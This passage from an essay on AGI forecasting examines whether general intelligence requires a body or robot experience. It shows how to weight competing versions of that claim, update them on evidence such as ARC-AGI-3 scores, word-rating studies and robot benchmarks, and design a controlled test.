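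The robot step also involves the second mistake on the list if robots turn out to be unnecessary. A forecaster who thinks there is an even chance that transformative AGI needs robots should average the 60 per cent with the 100 per cent that applies if it doesn't, and use 80 per cent. The product then becomes about 0.5 per cent. Forecasters should multiply the probabilities of steps that must all happen, and average over the possibilities when it is unclear whether a step is necessary.

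### How other forecasts treat robots

Most published models of AI timelines have no separate step for robotics. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast estimates how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when developers could afford it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think she underestimates how much computing the brain does. Because forecasts like Cotra's give no separate date for physical experience, their dates will be too early if the physical-experience claim is true and the chips arrive before the robot data. If the weak claim is true, the error may be small, because developers can use computing power for simulation. Cotra now treats physical work separately in her forecasts of self-sufficient AI.

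The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, forecasts two milestones, neither of which includes physical work. The first, an Automated Coder, arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The second, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is defined as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both forecasters moved their medians for it about a year and a half earlier.

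The model behind these dates relies on the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, and uses no information about robots. In its next update, the AI Futures Project improved the modelling, again without information about robots, and found slightly shorter timelines.

That is reasonable for the first milestone even if the physical-experience claim is true, because AI systems already write a great deal of software without having learned from robots. The claim would matter for getting from the first milestone to the second. An AI that lacked something only physical experience could supply might replace programmers on schedule and then fail to match the best experts at, say, designing engines. Someone who takes the claim seriously could accept the group's dates for automated coding and use a mixture only for the later milestone.

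The group's medians also don't show how likely its members think it is that AGI needs a body. As the example with the strong claim showed, a forecaster can give a small probability to a long delay and still have an early median. In April 2025, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, one forecaster in the group put AGI one year after a superhuman coder. That would leave robots very little time to gather the missing experience, unless they had started well before, but the forecaster may still have given a small probability to a long delay. Readers would need the later part of the forecast, such as the chance of no AGI by 2060, to see that probability.

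A member of the AI Futures Project said that another year of data should generally narrow a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but might not if AGI looked further away. Uncertainty would then spread over more years, partly because computing power and human labour are expected to grow more slowly in the distant future. The example above assumes a constant chance of AGI each year, so it probably makes the tail too short if progress slows in this way.

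### Choosing the weights without counting a doubt twice

A forecaster who is sceptical about AI in general may already have allowed for the possibility that AGI needs a body. Suppose someone gives a 35 per cent chance of AGI by 2032, having lowered it from 50 partly because robots are clumsy. If they use 35 per cent as the "no body" row of the mixture and reduce the other rows in proportion, the first set of weights gives 31 per cent and the second gives 19, but the clumsiness of robots has lowered the forecast twice. They can avoid this by asking what they would predict if they knew for certain that AGI needed no body, and putting that number in the "no body" row.

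It can be hard to tell which factors a forecaster's general doubt already covers. The forecaster who put AGI a year after a superhuman coder chose 2030 for the coder, although two versions of a model gave 2027 and 2028. He explained that the model might be confused, have a poor framework or leave out important factors. If a missing body was among the factors he had in mind, adding a separate delay for it would count it twice. The disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland is even harder to break down into specific factors. A member of the AI Futures Project guessed that, apart from the model's settings, the biggest difference between their forecasts of automated coding was their intuition about how far progress in coding agents would go.

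LeCun's argument is also easy to double count. The need he sees for a new architecture would delay AI for office work too, so his doubts belong in the estimated date for everything else that AGI needs. Someone who also gives the physical-experience claim more weight because of those doubts lowers the forecast twice for the same reason.

The hypotheses may also be related to the other dates. If AGI needs large amounts of robot experience, then language models lack something important, and their rapid progress so far is a worse guide to what they will achieve. The chance that everything else will be ready by 2032 might then be 40 per cent instead of 50, and the chance of AGI under the physical-experience claim would fall from 15 per cent to 12. This adjustment is legitimate as long as the forecaster makes it only in that row.

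A long list of hypotheses can mislead, just as a long list of steps can. *Multiple stage* errors make an outcome look too unlikely, and *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which someone lists many ways an event could happen and makes it look too likely. This can happen in a mixture even though the weights must add up to 1. Someone who considers three versions of the necessity claim separately and gives each 20 per cent has put a 60 per cent chance on AGI needing a body, without asking whether they believe that total. It is safer to decide first how likely it is that AGI needs a body in any sense, and then divide that probability among the versions.

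Converting the weights to odds helps to check them. The first forecaster's weight of 0.02 on the strong claim means odds of 49 to 1 against it, and the second's 0.20 means 4 to 1 against. The 0.20 is hard to defend, because a copy of a model trained with a body would be identical to the original without ever having had a body. The first forecaster's 0.08 on the physical-experience claim may be too low, since robots still do badly at tasks they attempt without any demonstrations, and the kitten that only watched did not develop normal vision. However, good results from human video support a low weight.

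A forecaster who finds weights of 0.08 and 0.30 equally plausible for that claim can use their average, 0.19. This gives the same forecast as averaging the results from the two weights, because a mixture is a weighted sum. If the extra weight comes from the "no body" hypothesis, the first forecaster's chance of AGI by 2032 falls from 44 to 40 per cent.

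## Observations that would confirm or refute the claim

The weights in a mixture should change as results come in, but only when a result is more likely under some versions of the claim than under others. Everyone expects a cheap robot vacuum to get stuck under a sofa now and then, so seeing it happen shouldn't change anyone's forecast of AGI.

### What each version predicts

| Version | What it predicts | What would count against it |
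|---|---|---|
| Strong necessity claim | No system will match people across the cognitive range while it runs on a server without a body. A system that does match them will lose some of its abilities when an engineer disconnects its body. | A model on a server matches people across the range, or a model that controls a robot does equally well at cognitive tasks once disconnected |
| Physical-experience claim | Models with little robot data will fall short of people at some cognitive abilities, however much text, video and simulated practice they get. Robot data will close the gap. | A model with little robot data matches people across the range, or robot data helps with those abilities no more than other data does |
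| Weak necessity claim | Models that learn only from text will fall short, and records of action or practice in simulation will close the gap. | A model that has learned only from text matches people across the range |
| Definitional claim | Nothing about minds | No result, though a robot that did the physical work would satisfy it |

A defender of the strong claim could still insist that the disconnected model is no longer generally intelligent. No experiment could refute that, but it also has no implications for when AI will gain any particular ability.

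The weak claim is hard to refute because leading models now learn from pictures as well as text. If one of them matched people across the range of tasks, a defender could say that the pictures had supplied the records of action. To rule this out, a company would have to train a very large model on text alone, which it has little commercial reason to do. This difficulty matters less because the weak claim usually implies the shortest delay. The physical-experience claim is most worth testing, since it can imply a long delay and experiments could refute it.

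### How much a result should change a forecast

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports or undermines a claim:

likelihood ratio = chance of the result if the claim is true / chance of the result if it is false

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The second forecaster from the earlier example gave 20 per cent to the strong claim and 30 per cent to the physical-experience claim, for a total 50 per cent chance that AGI needs physical machines, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose a test is planned of whether a model without a body can learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person. The forecaster puts the chance of success at 20 per cent if AGI needs physical machines and 60 per cent if it doesn't. If the model succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.6, or one third, so the odds fall to 1 to 3 and the probability to 25 per cent.

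If the forecaster keeps the other proportions the same, the new weights are 0.10 for the strong claim, 0.15 for the physical-experience claim, 0.45 for the weak claim and 0.30 for no body. The chance of AGI by 2032 rises from 27 to 35 per cent. If the model had failed, the ratio would have been 0.8/0.4, or 2, and the probability that AGI needs physical machines would have risen to 67 per cent.

These percentages are invented, and the dispute is mostly about what they should be. Someone who thinks the games have nothing to do with bodies might say 60 per cent in both cases, which gives a ratio of 1 and leaves their confidence in the claim unchanged. This is consistent, but they couldn't have cited a failure as support either.

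The ratios for two successes also can't simply be multiplied together, because a model that does well at one difficult test is more likely to do well at another for reasons unrelated to bodies. Multiplying by a second ratio of one third would reduce the 25 per cent to 10, but the correct reduction depends on how surprising the second success is, given the first.

### Research mathematics

AI systems without bodies now solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which people had been trying to prove since the 1970s. The conjecture concerns networks of points and lines in which no single line is the only link between two parts. It holds that every such network has a set of loops that together run along each line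 exactly twice.

Anthropic makes similar claims for Claude Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* reports that the model answered two open questions about black holes on its own. A team of 1,000 copies also checked the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by computer in 30 hours. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, had completed 26 per cent of that task in 18 hours.

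These results are weak evidence against the claim that AGI needs a body, because many people who make that claim expected such results. Turing put mathematics on his 1948 list of things to try with a brain that had no body, and Moravec's paradox predicts that formal reasoning will come early. For someone who accepts the paradox, success in mathematics was nearly as likely if AGI needs a body as if it doesn't.

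The results are stronger evidence against the view that all abstract concepts require bodily experience. Bakshi draws on the idea that people construct abstract concepts from bodily ones through metaphor, as when they speak of grasping a point. A defender can answer that the models learned mathematics from texts by people with bodies, and so acquired the concepts second-hand. If so, second-hand concepts are good enough for original mathematics, and the defender needs to explain which abilities require first-hand ones.

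### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence because it tests something that advocates of embodiment often say a machine can't learn from text. It consists of abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions. Players must experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who finished it.

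The September 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra depend on the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scores 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scores 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long conversations.

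On the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and an average of 51.7 per cent fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games the systems solved. If a lifetime of handling objects gives people a general talent for exploring new situations, it didn't give them an advantage here.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers object to the higher score because rival developers can't use the same harness. That objection matters for comparing companies but has little to do with bodies, since Astra had no body under either harness. The 37-point difference between the two scores seems to come mainly from memory. On the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much it reasoned, while on the Provider Adapter harness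 it never fell below 96.7 per cent.

OpenAI had already found the same thing with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored poorly on the official harness. Its score tripled when OpenAI turned on two settings that let the model keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings. Anyone who had blamed its low scores on a lack of experience of acting in the world would have been mostly wrong. Other failures may have similarly ordinary causes.

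#### What the games leave out

A defender of embodiment can reply that ARC-AGI-3 omits almost everything a body has to deal with. ARC Prize accepts much of this. The games follow fixed rules, have definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Spiegel's objection to the Othello experiments also applies, because a player can write down everything about the state of a game. Astra invented a shorthand to do this, recording the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and the order of its planned moves. A kitchen is harder to describe in shorthand. The games also pause while the model computes its next move, and nothing in them slips, spills or wears out.

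The reply is fair, but it has to identify an ability that the games don't test. If the missing ability is handling objects, the argument becomes the definitional claim. If it is learning cause and effect by acting, the games do test that, at least in a simple form, and Astra did better than a typical person. The best remaining candidate is coping with a world that is noisy, continuous and only partly visible, which is a cognitive ability that people use for more than manual work. But if a model could learn it from a realistic simulator, that would support the weak claim, not the physical-experience claim.

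The result also fits Ma and Narayanan's view that an agent can learn about causes in a digital world with consistent rules. They add that without interaction, a program could predict patterns but couldn't generalise beyond its training. If they are right, practice in digital environments should improve a model's understanding of causes about as much as practice with a robot does.

### How models rate words about the senses and movement

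The most direct evidence that models without bodies lack something comes from comparisons of how models and people understand words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used two large collections of people's ratings of words. Seven of the rating scales, such as how exciting a word is, don't ask directly about bodily experience. Six are about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five are about movement, such as how much people experience something through actions of the torso.

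Xu and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to four language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, and had each rate about 4,442 words four times. They measured how well each model agreed with individual people and, because people also disagree about words, compared this with how well people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

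| Scales | GPT-4 | The other three models together |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly about the body (7) | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses (6) | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement (5) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Comparing words on one scale at a time can miss how concepts relate to one another. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but people consider pasta much more similar to noodles than to roses. So Xu and colleagues also compared the distances between words when all the scales in a group are combined. For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was only 0.13 standard deviations lower on the senses than on the first group of scales, but 1.87 lower on movement. For the two Google models, it was more than two standard deviations lower on both.

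The weak claim predicts this pattern, and people who think AGI needs no body would have been less likely to predict it. I would put the likelihood ratio only a little above 1, because people may write less about which part of the body they use than about how they feel. Text would then contain less of the relevant information whether or not minds need bodies. The gap also narrowed a great deal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and both are now old models.

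The questions are also close to asking the models whether they have bodies. Chalmers thinks a mind without senses is possible, but he would expect such a mind to have trouble with concepts of sensation and bodily action. The ratings don't show that the models reason worse about anything else. Xu and colleagues point out that excitement is related to bodily states, yet GPT-4's ratings of excitement agreed with people's as well as people's agreed with one another. A more useful test would be whether a model uses its knowledge of the senses unprompted. A model might rate the smell of roses correctly when asked, and still ignore smell when it decides which words belong together.

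#### What adding pictures did

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images and text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. The models trained on images agreed more closely with people on the scales related to vision, and also on touch, though they had no touch data. Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where several of the researchers work, calls these models "grounded" in its summary of the study.

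If pictures alone can improve a model's grasp of touch, that counts somewhat against the physical-experience claim, which requires machines to act. But comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 can't isolate the effect of pictures, since GPT-4 probably differs in many ways besides having learned from them. Researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with pictures and one without.

Researchers could also repeat the UCLA test on each new model. In that test, leading models often failed to see a moving person in a pattern of dots. If models trained on more video learned to recognise the figures, that would support the weak claim over the physical-experience claim. If only models trained on robot data learned to do so, that would support the physical-experience claim over the weak one.

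### Language models in charge of robots

If understanding the physical world takes large amounts of robot experience, models built mainly from text and pictures should be bad at controlling robots, and until recently they were. On RoboDojo, which tests how well an AI system can control a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6 per cent, GPT-6 Astra 29.8 and Fable 5.2 64.9, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 39.4, according to Journal du Net.

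thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 also beat "most AI systems built specifically to control robots". Ma and colleagues' robot model completed 14 per cent of its attempts on RoboDojo, though the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. In a video from Anthropic, physical robots under Fable 5.2's control solve a puzzle cube, draw a picture of a robot and unscrew a bottle cap. Spirit AI's chief scientist had named bottle caps as something his company's robots still struggled with.

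These results make the physical-experience claim less plausible, because general-purpose models seem to be acquiring physical skill that their developers never taught them directly. However, Anthropic ran the tests on its own model. It reports that Fable 5.2 does well even at robotics tasks "on which it has never explicitly been trained", which leaves open whether the model was trained on other robotics tasks. If such training explains the jump from 27.6 to 64.9 per cent, the result shows only that robot practice transfers to new robot tasks, which is not in dispute. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing how much robot data, real or simulated, it used.

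In Project Fetch, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't program a robot dog to fetch a ball. This is weak evidence that AI lacks something only bodies can teach, because the human teams, who have bodies, had failed at this too. A fairer comparison would have the model steer the dog step by step while watching through its camera, which is closer to how RoboDojo works.

### People who grow up without sight, touch or movement

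Some people develop general intelligence without experiences that most people have in childhood. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people born with little or no sight understood and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. They must have learned most of this from language, because nobody can feel or hear a colour. Kim Stenger, the law clerk whom Brooks quotes, has never had a sense of touch. Children who are born without arms or never learn to walk ordinarily develop the full range of cognitive abilities. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, and learned language from words her teacher spelled into her hand.

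Between them, these cases show that a person can do without sight, hearing, touch or much of the usual movement. They are also evidence against the idea that a mind needs much physical action. A child who can barely move takes in plenty of sensory information but acts on objects very little, much like a model that learns from video.

No case shows that a person can do without all of these at once. Keller had touch and could move freely, and Stenger can see and move. People with very little movement can still direct their eyes and get other people to do things for them, so they still act on the world. Chalmers thinks a human born with no working senses would very likely never develop the ability to think. The cases therefore fit the weak claim that some contact with the world is necessary but no particular kind is.

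Human cases also can't tell us exactly what a machine needs. A blind or immobile child's brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years in ancestors that could see and move, so it may start life with expectations about space and objects that a neural network has to learn. A defender of the physical-experience claim can say that a machine must acquire through robot work what the child inherits. But this defence weakens the analogy between machines and children, so the defender can't also argue that machines must learn by touching and moving because children do.

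### The test that would separate the versions

None of this evidence shows whether physical experience improves general intelligence, because none of it varies physical experience while keeping everything else the same. An experiment could do this by starting with one language model, making several copies and giving each copy a different kind of extra training:

- recordings from robots at work;
- first-person video of people doing similar things;
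- practice in a physics simulator;
- practice in digital environments, such as games and computer programs;
- more text;
- recordings of something unfamiliar in which nobody acts, such as weather radar.

Researchers would then test every copy on tasks that involve no robot, such as mathematics, planning, explaining why a machine jammed, and working out an event's cause from a written account.

Every copy should get the same amount of computing and data, because a model usually improves with extra training of any kind. Matching the data is difficult because an hour of video can become many or few tokens, depending on how software encodes it. Researchers should probably run the comparison twice, once matching tokens and once matching computing. The model may already have seen most of the useful text, so robot data might help just because it was new. The weather recordings control for this because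 they would be new too.

| Result on tasks without a robot | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Robot recordings help clearly more than everything else | Physical-experience claim |
| Robot recordings, human video and simulation all help about equally, and more than the rest | Weak necessity claim |
| Digital practice helps as much as those three | Grounding without a body |
| Nothing helps more than text | No need for a body, at least at the scale of the test |

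The experiments closest to this each leave out a part. Ma and colleagues compared equal hours of human and robot recordings but tested the results only on robots. Xu and colleagues tested concepts without robots but compared finished commercial models that differ in many ways. If a company has run the full comparison, the result has not entered the public debate. Brooks, LeCun, and Ma and Narayanan all argue without such a result.

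A negative result would be hard to interpret if the test was small. Some skills may appear suddenly once there is enough data, as Dyna's lockbox result suggests, so a defender could always say that general intelligence needs ten times more robot data than the test used. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing several amounts of robot data and looking at the trend. If scores on tasks without a robot didn't rise between 1,000 and 100,000 hours of data, a sudden improvement at a million would still be possible, but unlikely.

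Another result would support the view that bodies are useful, but not that AGI needs them. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, and they suggest that interactive experience might reduce the amount of text needed. Suppose a model with robot experience matched a text-only model's score after training on a tenth as much text. Bodies would then make learning more efficient, but AGI wouldn't have to wait for them, because developers already have the text.

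### Fixing the predictions in advance

When language models became fluent without grounding, many people who think AGI needs a body began arguing that other abilities require one instead. Revising the claim this way can be reasonable, but if they revise it after every result, no result can refute it.

The other side can have the same problem. Because Ma and Narayanan hold that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition, no failure at physical reasoning could count against their view. Live Science quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who expects people to look back on AGI as having arrived around now, perhaps with Astra. ARC Prize handled this better. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it kept to that when Astra's score came close to perfect. It also admitted that it had been wrong about the number of moves to expect.

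Bakshi offers a more formal example, with five predictions, each tied to a named family of benchmarks and a condition that would disconfirm it. These conditions are particularly important because Bakshi argues that gains on existing benchmarks don't show that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence, and could otherwise dismiss any good score. Bakshi also describes studies in which language models matched or beat people at standard tests of understanding other minds, and others in which performance fell substantially when researchers reworded the questions. A good prediction should therefore specify whether the test includes reworded questions.

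A prediction about bodies needs at least the following:

- the version of the claim that it tests;
- the tasks, including new and reworded ones that the model can't have seen;
- the most robot data a model may have learned from and still count as lacking physical experience;
- a date;
- the chance of the result if the claim is true and if it is false.

A defender of the physical-experience claim might write, "By the end of 2028, no model trained on less than 100,000 hours of robot recordings will match the median adult on these tests of cause and effect, space and planning. I put the chance of this at 80 per cent if my claim is true and 30 per cent if it is false." A critic could dispute the 30 per cent before anyone knew the result. Because of the limit on robot data, companies that wanted credit for passing would also have to disclose what they had trained on.

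A person may switch to another version of the claim after a result that counts against theirs, but the implied delay has to change too. In the invented mixture, AGI had a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2032 under the physical-experience claim and 40 per cent under the weak claim. Someone who switches from the physical-experience claim to the weak one because a model learned enough from video can still believe that AGI needs experience of action, but can't keep a forecast that assumed this experience had to come from robots.
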